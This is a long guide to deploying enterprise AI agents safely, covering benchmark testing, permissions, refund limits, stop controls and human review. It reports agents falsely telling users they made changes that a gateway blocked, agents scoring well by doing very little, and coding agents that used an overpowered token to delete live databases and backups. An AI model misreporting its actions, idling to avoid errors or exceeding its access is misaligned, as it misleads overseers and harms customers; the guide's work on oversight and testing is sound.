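Most tests measure whether an agent can finish a task. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when they can't or shouldn't carry out a request. Era is a product that simulates a company's records and business software. The researchers gave agents access to ten simulated systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support requests and the chat service Slack. The agents could read everything, but a gateway blocked and recorded every change they attempted.

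In October 2026, the researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each flagged run before it counted as a violation. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918, or 40 per cent, contained a violation. The largest group, 290 runs, contained false claims about actions or records, most often that the agent had made a change that the gateway had refused. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. In 10 of the task's 57 runs, it told the clinic that the record was up to date although the correction had failed.

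When an agent tells a clinic it has made a correction that it hasn't made, the failure is hard to find later because it adds no wrong entry to the database and the clinic believes the correction is there. An insurer's scoring rules should therefore require checking every action the agent reports against the claims system.

An agent's conduct in one kind of work did not predict its conduct in another. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but it had 12 violations in 36 runs on tasks with confidential fields or misleading documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and orders, but in only 3 of 36 on the other tasks. An insurer that has tested its agent on burst pipes therefore knows little about how it would answer complaints.

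An agent can also avoid violations by doing very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates, at 23 per cent, but did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same violation rate but did the task correctly in 88 of 123. To catch excessive caution, Sadon and colleagues gave some tasks a "safe twin", which looks the same but contains a request that the agent should carry out. In one task, a customer falsely claims that the company has approved a 20 per cent credit, and in its twin, staff have approved it. The insurer could pair a claim for a leak that began before the policy started with a similar claim for a leak that began the day after it started.

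The researchers built something into each task that could lead an agent astray, and no person approved the agents' actions, so the 40 per cent figure is not a forecast for ordinary offices. The count could also be too low, because people read only the runs that the code had flagged. The researchers also decided how to score some unclear cases after seeing a first version of the results, which raised the violation rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 17 to 22 per cent. An insurer comparing two agents should settle as many such questions as it can before it knows which agent would benefit.

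### What a test can't show, and what should block release

A test of 200 claims has about an 82 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in a thousand. Even a long period without failures only puts an upper limit on how common they could be. A test also cannot show how customers will change their behaviour once they know that an agent reads their claims, or whether handlers will check its work as carefully after six months. The insurer has to test the affected parts again when it changes the model, a tool or a skill file.

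The head of claims should set the minimum acceptable results before the final test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends both this and keeping the measurements separate. In a combined score, a high success rate could offset several attempts at forbidden payments.

The pass mark also has to allow for luck. Chatrath and colleagues approve an agent only if the lower end of the plausible range for its true accuracy reaches the target. Suppose the insurer wants at least 95 per cent of decisions to be right and tests the agent on 200 unseen claims. If it gets 192 right, it scores 96 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets the target, the insurer can accept no more than four errors.

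Some failures should block release however well the agent scores on average. If the agent tries to pay the wrong account, sends one customer's details to another or tells a customer that it has made a payment when it hasn't, the insurer should find the cause and add a control outside the model before going further. The insurer should also delay release if the handlers can't agree on the answers to a common kind of claim, or if the records are too incomplete to show how the agent reached its decisions.

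An agent that fails the test could still draft decisions for handlers to make, or handle only the claims it does well. But if the insurer looks at the final results, finds that slow leaks caused most of the errors and stops giving the agent those claims, it has used the results to redesign the agent's job. It then needs to test the agent on unseen burst-pipe claims to find out whether the agent is fit for the narrower job.

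## Setting the agent's permissions, approval points and means of stopping it

An agent that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, and its permissions determine how much harm each mistake can do. If the insurer's claims agent can only recommend payments, misreading a policy gives a handler a bad recommendation, but if it can also release money, the same mistake costs the insurer or the customer. The deployer therefore has to decide, for each action the agent could take, whether it may act alone, only with a person's agreement, or never.

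### Singapore's framework

One official guide to these decisions is the Singapore government's framework, which IMDA updated in May. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, lists its four parts: organisations should limit the risks before they start, make people accountable for the agent, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

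IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Errors become more likely when an agent chooses its own steps, handles complex tasks or reads material from outside the organisation. They do more harm when the agent can see sensitive data or make changes that are hard to reverse. The framework leaves each organisation to set its own figures, so it doesn't give the insurer a payment limit or an acceptable error rate. Its case studies are useful worked examples, but they describe companies' own systems and contain few figures on failures, so they are weak evidence that the advice prevents accidents.

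### Sorting actions by the harm an error could do

One of those companies, the software firm Dayos, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how serious an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. For another 30 per cent, such as faulty connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. Most organisations in VentureBeat's August survey were less cautious than Dayos with live systems, or planned to be.

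Dayos also classes requests for access as low-risk and fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access given to the wrong person, but that person may already have seen a colleague's salary. An organisation should therefore consider whether it can reverse the effects of an action, as well as the entry in the system. It should also ask who would bear the harm and how soon anyone would notice. A firm that pays an invoice twice will probably find the error in its own accounts, but it may not discover that it wrongly rejected a claim if the customer never complains.

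| Can staff undo it? | Harm from one error, and who bears it | When an error would show | Oversight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Little; the firm | At once, in use | No review | Looking up an order; drafting a note for a colleague |
| Yes, cheaply | Small; the firm | Within days | Later review | Sorting messages; small refunds |
| Partly, if someone acts quickly | Moderate; the firm or a customer | While the agent works | Live monitoring | Web chats with customers; updating records in batches |
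| With difficulty | Large, or borne by someone outside the firm | Late or never | Prior approval | Large payments; rejecting a claim |
| No | Severe | Too late to repair | Prohibition | Deleting live records and their backups; changing its own permissions |

Most actions fit different rows in different columns, so the organisation should start with the strictest row that applies. For example, wrongly rejecting a £10 claim does little financial harm, but the customer bears the loss and nobody may notice the error, so a handler should approve each rejection.

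The organisation can also make an action easier to undo. If it holds the agent's letters for an hour before sending them, an employee can read a sample and cancel any that are wrong.

### Money limits for a refund agent

The refund agent that handles 500 requests a week shows how the classes work with money; all the figures in this example are illustrative. The head of customer service can estimate the amount above which approval pays for itself by dividing the cost of one review by the chance that the review prevents an error:

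limit = cost of a review ÷ (share of refunds the agent pays wrongly × share of those errors the reviewer catches)

Suppose a four-minute review costs £1.20 in wages, the agent wrongly pays 2 refunds in 100, and the reviewer catches every error. The limit is then £1.20 ÷ (0.02 × 1), or £60. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the limit rises to £120, because each review prevents less loss on average. In that case the firm should try to improve the reviews before it raises the limit.

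The formula counts only money that the firm loses, so it can't set the rule for refusals, which cost the customer.

| Action | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Read the order, payment and messages of the customer who wrote | No review |
| Refund up to £60 per order to the card that the customer used | Later review of 50 a week |
| Discuss a complaint by web chat | Live monitoring |
| Refund between £60 and £500 to the same card | Prior approval |
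| Refuse a refund of any size | Prior approval |
| Refund more than £500, pay a different card or account, or change these limits | Prohibition; an employee does it |

If the agent proposes 30 refusals a week, checking them at four minutes each adds two hours to the seven hours the support worker already spends on refunds.

The agent needs a daily cap on total refunds as well as a limit on each one, because it can repeat the same error hundreds of times. If it pays 450 small refunds a week, averaging £20, it pays out about £1,300 a day. If a fault made it give every customer £60, a daily cap of £2,000 would stop it after 33 payments. The head of customer service may need to raise the cap after Christmas, and should set a date for lowering it again. IMDA describes a similar control at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources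 director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to the base salaries plus a margin.

### Technical limits that enforce the rules

Ordinary software has to enforce these rules, because an agent can ignore an instruction, as Replit's coding assistant did. IMDA recommends controls that prevent the agent from calling a forbidden tool. At the retailer, the payment system should reject an unapproved £61 refund, whatever the model has written.

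The agent should also have its own account instead of borrowing an employee's, so that the organisation can trace the agent's actions and withdraw its access without affecting an employee's. The account should have only the access the task requires, such as permission to read orders but not to edit them. Read-only access stops the agent from altering a record, but the agent could still show it to the wrong person. As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent greater rights than they have. When a support worker asks the refund agent about an order, the agent can use the worker's access rights. When a customer asks, it should see only that customer's orders.

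The consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information that a user was not allowed to see. It used seven accounts with different access rights to four areas of the business. From each account, testers asked increasingly indirect questions about the areas it had no access to, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A small firm could run a simple version in an afternoon with two accounts.

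Before the agent works on live systems, staff should run it in a test environment, a copy of those systems with no real money or customers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends running complete tasks there and checking both the agent's final answer and which files, records and outside services it changed. The test environment shouldn't contain any password or access key for the live systems.

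If an error still gets through, the organisation needs logs to find it and a way to roll back, which means restoring the systems to an earlier state. The agent must not be able to delete the logs or the backups. Staff should practise restoring a backup, since they may otherwise discover during an emergency that it is incomplete. Rollback can correct a customer's record, for example, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

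Firms that buy software with built-in agents have less control over how those agents work. The drug company MSD therefore confines each supplier's agent to that supplier's product by default. Suppliers test their agents inside their own products but may not have tested every combination with a customer's other systems.

### Three cases of excessive access

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a task in a test environment. It found an access token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

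The token had far more power than its purpose required. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder writes that the company created it for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete live data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The founder alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. According to Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*, PocketOS's staff then rebuilt records from payment receipts and email logs until Railway restored the data from backups at another site.

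Railway already had a safeguard, but it didn't cover the agent's command. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company held deletions for 48 hours when a person made them on its website, but carried them out immediately when a program sent the command. It now holds both for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and is making it easier to restrict what a token can do. A deployer can also reduce this risk by searching the agent's computer for stored keys, checking what each one allows, and keeping a backup that none of them can reach.

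Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, describes a more recent case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database in July after mistaking it for the test version. The agent had unrestricted rights. It reported the loss and said it was responsible, but backups restored only part of the data. An instruction to leave the live database alone would not have helped, because the agent had confused the two databases. Giving it a test account with no access to the live database would have prevented the deletion.

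The third case is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of editing. An agent that works on video files can usually read the originals and save new versions elsewhere without having permission to delete the originals.

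Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such accidents, in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't show how common such damage is, because that also depends on how many agents are in use.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Many agents ask for permission before an important action. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, a person must know what it can do and how it tends to fail, see its actions in a form they can understand, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three conditions. Passi and Singh observe that developers often concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

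Suppose the refund agent asks a support worker: "Refund £180 for order 48213? Approve or reject." The worker knows the refund policy but may not know that the agent often overlooks partial returns. The prompt shows the amount but not the evidence the agent used, and the worker can't change the amount or ask for another check. Rejecting the refund stops this payment but does nothing about any others the agent has made with the same mistake. The prompt makes the agent wait, but it falls short on all four conditions.

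A better request would show that the customer paid £180 for two lamps on 3 November, reports that one arrived broken, and has had no earlier refund. It would also show that the agent hasn't confirmed the price of a single lamp. The worker could approve the refund, change it to £90, send it back with a question, or pause all refunds for partial returns. The worker's training would cover the agent's usual errors.

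A summary is more useful to the worker than a full record, which can be too long to help. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. But the model shouldn't be the summary's only source. If an agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. Ordinary software should therefore supply facts such as the name of the database, the amount and the recipient.

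Organisations can also reduce the number of approval requests. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking, but by default needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets its developers run coding agents in a sandbox, where the agents can run some commands without asking each time. IMDA recommends that the software refuse a request if nobody is available to approve it. The refund would then wait for the support worker, which may annoy the customer, but the firm won't pay out £180 by mistake.

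### Stopping the agent and continuing by hand

PocketOS's staff could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. When actions are this fast, an organisation needs limits to prevent the first error or backups to repair it, and a stop control to prevent further errors. Sending the agent a message to stop is unreliable, because the model has to read and follow it. An employee should be able to block the agent's account in the payment system and cancel any pending refunds. A separate control for stopping only refunds is also useful, because the agent can then continue to answer questions about deliveries.

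Passi and Singh recommend naming the people who may stop an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records and order it to repeat a task. At the retailer, any support worker should be able to pause refunds without asking a manager, since a false alarm delays them by only a few hours. Only the head of customer service should be able to restart them. If the agent works at night, someone who can stop it has to be on call, or refunds should wait until morning.

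Software can also trigger a stop. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review, but halting the agent after a serious one until a person has looked into it. For the refund agent, an attempt to pay a different card might stop all refunds, while three failed searches for an order might only add a line to the next day's report.

The firm then has to do the work without the agent. If a refund takes ten minutes by hand, 500 requests a week take about 83 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. A firm that has moved those employees elsewhere needs to know whom it can call back, which customers to serve first and what to tell the others. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do essential work when agents take it over. Support workers could keep in practice by handling 20 refunds a week themselves, which would take a little over three hours.

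Someone other than the engineer who built the agent should lead the investigation. At the retailer this could be the risk officer, with a support worker to judge what the right refund would have been and the engineer to explain the system. This group should save the logs before anyone changes the agent. Some of the records may belong to the provider, so Passi and Singh advise deployers to secure access to them and the right to an independent assessment before adopting the system. They also recommend deciding in advance what counts as an incident. The definition should include cases where a wrong method happened to give the right result, as with the fruit flies.

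The cause may occur many steps before the visible error. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that shows only at step 50. The agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong, so the investigators should compare it with the log. They should also search for other refunds with the same fault, because affected customers may not know about it. Once the engineer has fixed the cause and the agent has passed the relevant tests again, the head of customer service can restart refunds, at first with prior approval for every payment.

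## Organising human review that catches errors

When the retailer restarts its refund agent and requires approval before each payment, it relies on support workers to catch the agent's mistakes. Most of the refunds they check will be right, which makes the wrong ones easier to miss. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial control. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for long when little happens, and Bainbridge cited laboratory studies that put the limit at about half an hour. Taking over also requires more skill than routine work, because something has gone wrong, yet the person now gets less practice.

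### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking would have shown it to be wrong. A reviewer may approve a wrong answer, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 per cent of the time in some scenarios, although they could have checked the information they needed. People learn to look less closely because trusting a system that is nearly always right saves time and usually does no harm, so the pilots weren't necessarily careless.

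Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they start to approve them without reading. People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a claim is different from searching a picture, but a reviewer whose agent is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 faces a similar difficulty.

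Reviewers' skill fades gradually. A claims handler who spends two years approving an agent's decisions may forget what makes a claim for a slow leak look suspicious.

A more accurate agent can be worth having even if reviewers get bored and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an agent gets 20 cases in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors, so 6 get through. If a better agent gets 5 wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent, 3 get through.

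### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

Warning reviewers about a fault doesn't ensure that they correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with hiring and lending decisions (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to return in a game. They used the results to train AI systems that recommended job and loan applicants. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI ignored both.

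The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 saw the fair AI's recommendations and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

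They didn't follow either AI blindly. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always agreeing with it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But a small, consistent influence from the AI can add up to discrimination over thousands of decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025), from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent it.

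Choosing who will add up numbers quickly is very different from real hiring, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But bias is also hard to see one decision at a time in real work. If the insurer's agent values claims from one district slightly too low, each decision may look reasonable to the handler, so someone has to compare the totals across districts.

### Radiologists who disagreed with AI

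A large hospital study seems more encouraging. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, studied 32,501 lung scans. Software flagged scans that appeared to show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and its results matched the radiologist's 97.8 per cent of the time. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes the remaining 2 per cent or so as cases in which radiologists overrode the AI. Respiratory Therapy reports that specialists examined these disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7 per cent of them. The radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, or 15 per cent of the confirmed total.

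These figures are good evidence that the radiologists added something, but they provide little evidence about automation bias. The specialists settled only disagreements between the software and the radiologist, so if both missed a clot, the scan counted as an agreement. The radiologists also interpreted scans themselves, which is more than a claims handler does when approving an agent's recommendation.

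A smaller study at three centres compared every result with a reference standard, so it could count shared mistakes. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* reports 43 errors by the AI alone, 29 by radiologists alone and 7 by the two together. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while most of the radiologists' errors were missed clots. The combination worked well partly because the AI and the radiologists tended to make different mistakes.

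Radiologists at another American hospital system overrode their AI less often over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans. When the AI flagged a clot, they rejected the finding 30 per cent of the time in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the study can't yet separate the two. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but death rates are a coarse measure of how carefully radiologists read scans.

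### When agents produce more than people can review

Software companies have met this problem early because agents write code quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

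| Share of pull requests | Before the surge | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers apparently gave little extra thought to the added work.

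The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so some of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, at least for catching faults that show up quickly. He and colleagues point out that reversals don't capture every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain, so problems may appear later. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Other evidence suggests that the strain is common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30 per cent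 of changes from people who ran fleets of agents. Part of that gap predates such agents, since the review rate for the people who later ran fleets was only about 50 per cent in early 2024.

The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents at work and did most of their checking afterwards. Many judged the result by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent, including one who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

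Some of these shortcuts are sensible. If a specialist has written good tests, running them may find more errors than reading every line. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is much riskier, because the reviewer is least likely to notice mistakes there. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers gave their agents small tasks. People who review longer tasks probably need shortcuts even more.

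### Whether people lose the skill to check

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. They compared 795 procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The doctors had spent an average of almost 28 years in the profession. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

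The AI may not have been responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the result. One possible factor is workload, since busier doctors may miss more. The study counted 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The patients also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

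A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
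| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither these doctors nor the experienced ones had clearly gained or lost skill by the end. But a few doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and a moderate loss is still possible. The results for experienced doctors fit anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish results fit a fall of between 11 and 47 per cent, so a fall of around 15 or 20 per cent would fit both, although the two studies counted different growths.

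Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later procedures, though it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

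The evidence that AI erodes skills is therefore weaker than 2025 headlines suggested. Skill loss may still be a greater danger with agents, because a doctor using AI still does the whole procedure, while a claims handler whose agent settles claims may stop investigating them altogether.

### How much review can catch

A deployer can estimate what its reviewers will achieve before it hires them. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 20 of them (2 per cent) wrong. Also suppose that each check takes three minutes and that reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in the cases they check.

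Checking every case takes 50 hours and catches 14 of the 20 errors. The other 6 get through even though a person has approved them. Checking a random 10 per cent sample takes 5 hours, but the sample contains only 2 errors on average.

The deployer could instead use software to flag the 20 per cent of cases that seem most likely to be wrong, for instance because the agent reported low confidence or the amount was unusual. Suppose these 200 cases contain 80 per cent of the errors.

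| What people check | Hours a day | Errors in the cases checked | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 50 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| A random 10% | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| The flagged 20% | 10 | 16 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| The flagged 20%, by two people separately | 20 | 16 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases catches four times as many errors per hour as checking everything. Two people checking the flagged cases separately catch slightly more errors than one person checking every case, in less than half the time. As with agents that check each other, this holds only if the two don't tend to miss the same errors.

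Reviewers can catch more errors in less time by checking only flagged cases carefully than by rushing through every case. If they spent one minute on each case and caught 40 per cent of the errors, they would catch 8 errors in almost 17 hours. If they instead spent three minutes on each flagged case, they would catch 11 in 10 hours.

The result depends heavily on how many of the errors are flagged. If only 40 per cent were, reviewers would catch 5.6 and more than 14 would get through. The deployer should therefore use the agent's confidence as a flag only if testing has shown that confidence is lower when the agent is wrong.

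Any flag can fail, so the deployer still needs to check a small random sample of the 800 unflagged cases. Checking 50 a day adds two and a half hours of work and should find about one error every six working days. This is inefficient if the only aim is to catch errors, but it also tests the flag. If reviewers start finding an error every day, the flag has probably stopped working. The deployer also has to allow for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors and find errors in 1.4 per cent of a random sample of all cases, the true error rate is about 2 per cent.

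Cases that need prior approval because of the harm an error could do still get a check, whether or not the software flags them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Few deployers know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they can estimate it by planting errors. An employee takes a closed case, adds a mistake that the agent often makes, and puts it in the reviewers' queue, while the software prevents it from reaching a customer. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 56 and 81 per cent. Airport security systems similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, as the picture-search experiment suggests, but that experiment didn't involve agents. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, or they may feel tricked.

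Reviewers can also judge a case before they see the agent's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. People using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they disliked the designs that worked best. A handler who decides a claim from scratch needs much longer than three minutes, so the insurer might reserve this method for its largest claims and a few others each week.

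Protected time means reviewers have hours set aside for checking and a limit on how many cases they take. He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They also advise firms to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. They make a good case for this because their study documents a decline when volume grew faster than the number of reviewers, but they didn't test whether a limit on cases would have prevented it.

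The evidence for rotating reviewers is less direct. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited applies to watching for rare signals, and a reviewer who reads varied cases may stay alert longer. But moving people between reviewing and other work is easy, and a handler who spends some days on claims the agent can't settle also gets practice. A deployer can check how long its own reviewers stay alert by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a shift.

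The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. This seems sensible but may not be enough. In the Polish study, the centres used AI only on some days, so doctors did 648 procedures without it while doing 734 with it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it. Practice probably helps more when someone checks the work. For example, the support workers who handle 20 refunds a week by hand could go through their mistakes with a colleague.

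The rate at which reviewers override the agent is easy to track, because the software already records it, but it is also easy to misread. Some of the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who opened few of the AI's alerts had the same override rate as those who opened many, with both groups agreeing with 81 per cent of its positive findings, even though the first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second checking it closely.

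A change in the rate, or a large difference between two people with similar work, is therefore a reason to look at individual cases. A senior handler should check some cases the reviewer approved as well as some the reviewer changed, because errors caused by automation bias will be among the approvals. The senior handler should then tell the reviewer the results. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

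### Whether reviewers are there to take the blame

Some critics argue that companies keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that chose it.

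The usual reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and that a named person has a reason to check carefully and the standing to demand better tools. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. It argues that companies spend money on oversight when the law makes someone liable, but only write a policy document when just their reputation is at risk. It offers no data to support this. The argument is plausible for a senior manager who can refuse to use the model, but much less so for a support worker who has 400 refunds to approve by the end of the day.

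A firm can use the review calculation to see when blaming reviewers is unfair. If its reviewers check 1,000 cases a day and it knows they catch 70 per cent of errors, it should expect 6 errors to get through even when everyone does the job properly. The manager who accepted that rate is responsible for those errors. If the firm gives two people six hours each to check all 1,000 cases, they have 43 seconds per case, and the manager is responsible for that too. A firm in Europe will also find it hard to call such lapses unforeseeable, because the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

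It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for approving a case without opening it if the reviewer had time to read it and the conditions for effective oversight were in place. Before the agent goes live, the firm should record the share of errors reviewers are expected to catch, the daily case limit and the name of the manager who set them. It should also let reviewers stop taking new cases when they reach the limit, even if customers have to wait until the next day.

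## Learning from operation and deciding when to reduce review

The retailer's support workers now approve every payment the refund agent makes, and the head of customer service will eventually want them to stop. The usual argument for reducing review is that the agent has run for months and people trust it more than they did. This experience can mean that the system has a record of corrected errors, that its operators have become better at supervising it, or that the provider has learned from other customers. The evidence that these make an agent more reliable is much stronger for some than for others.

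### A record of corrected errors

When a reviewer corrects an agent, the firm can turn the correction into a rule, a test or a change to the software. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this at a large Chinese delivery company, where auditors decide appeals over liability for damaged parcels. A language model drafted the system's first rules from recordings of two auditors at work. For 22 days the system suggested a decision on each appeal, while auditors still reviewed every case. When at least five errors shared a cause, the team changed one or two rules and reran past cases to check that the change hadn't broken anything.

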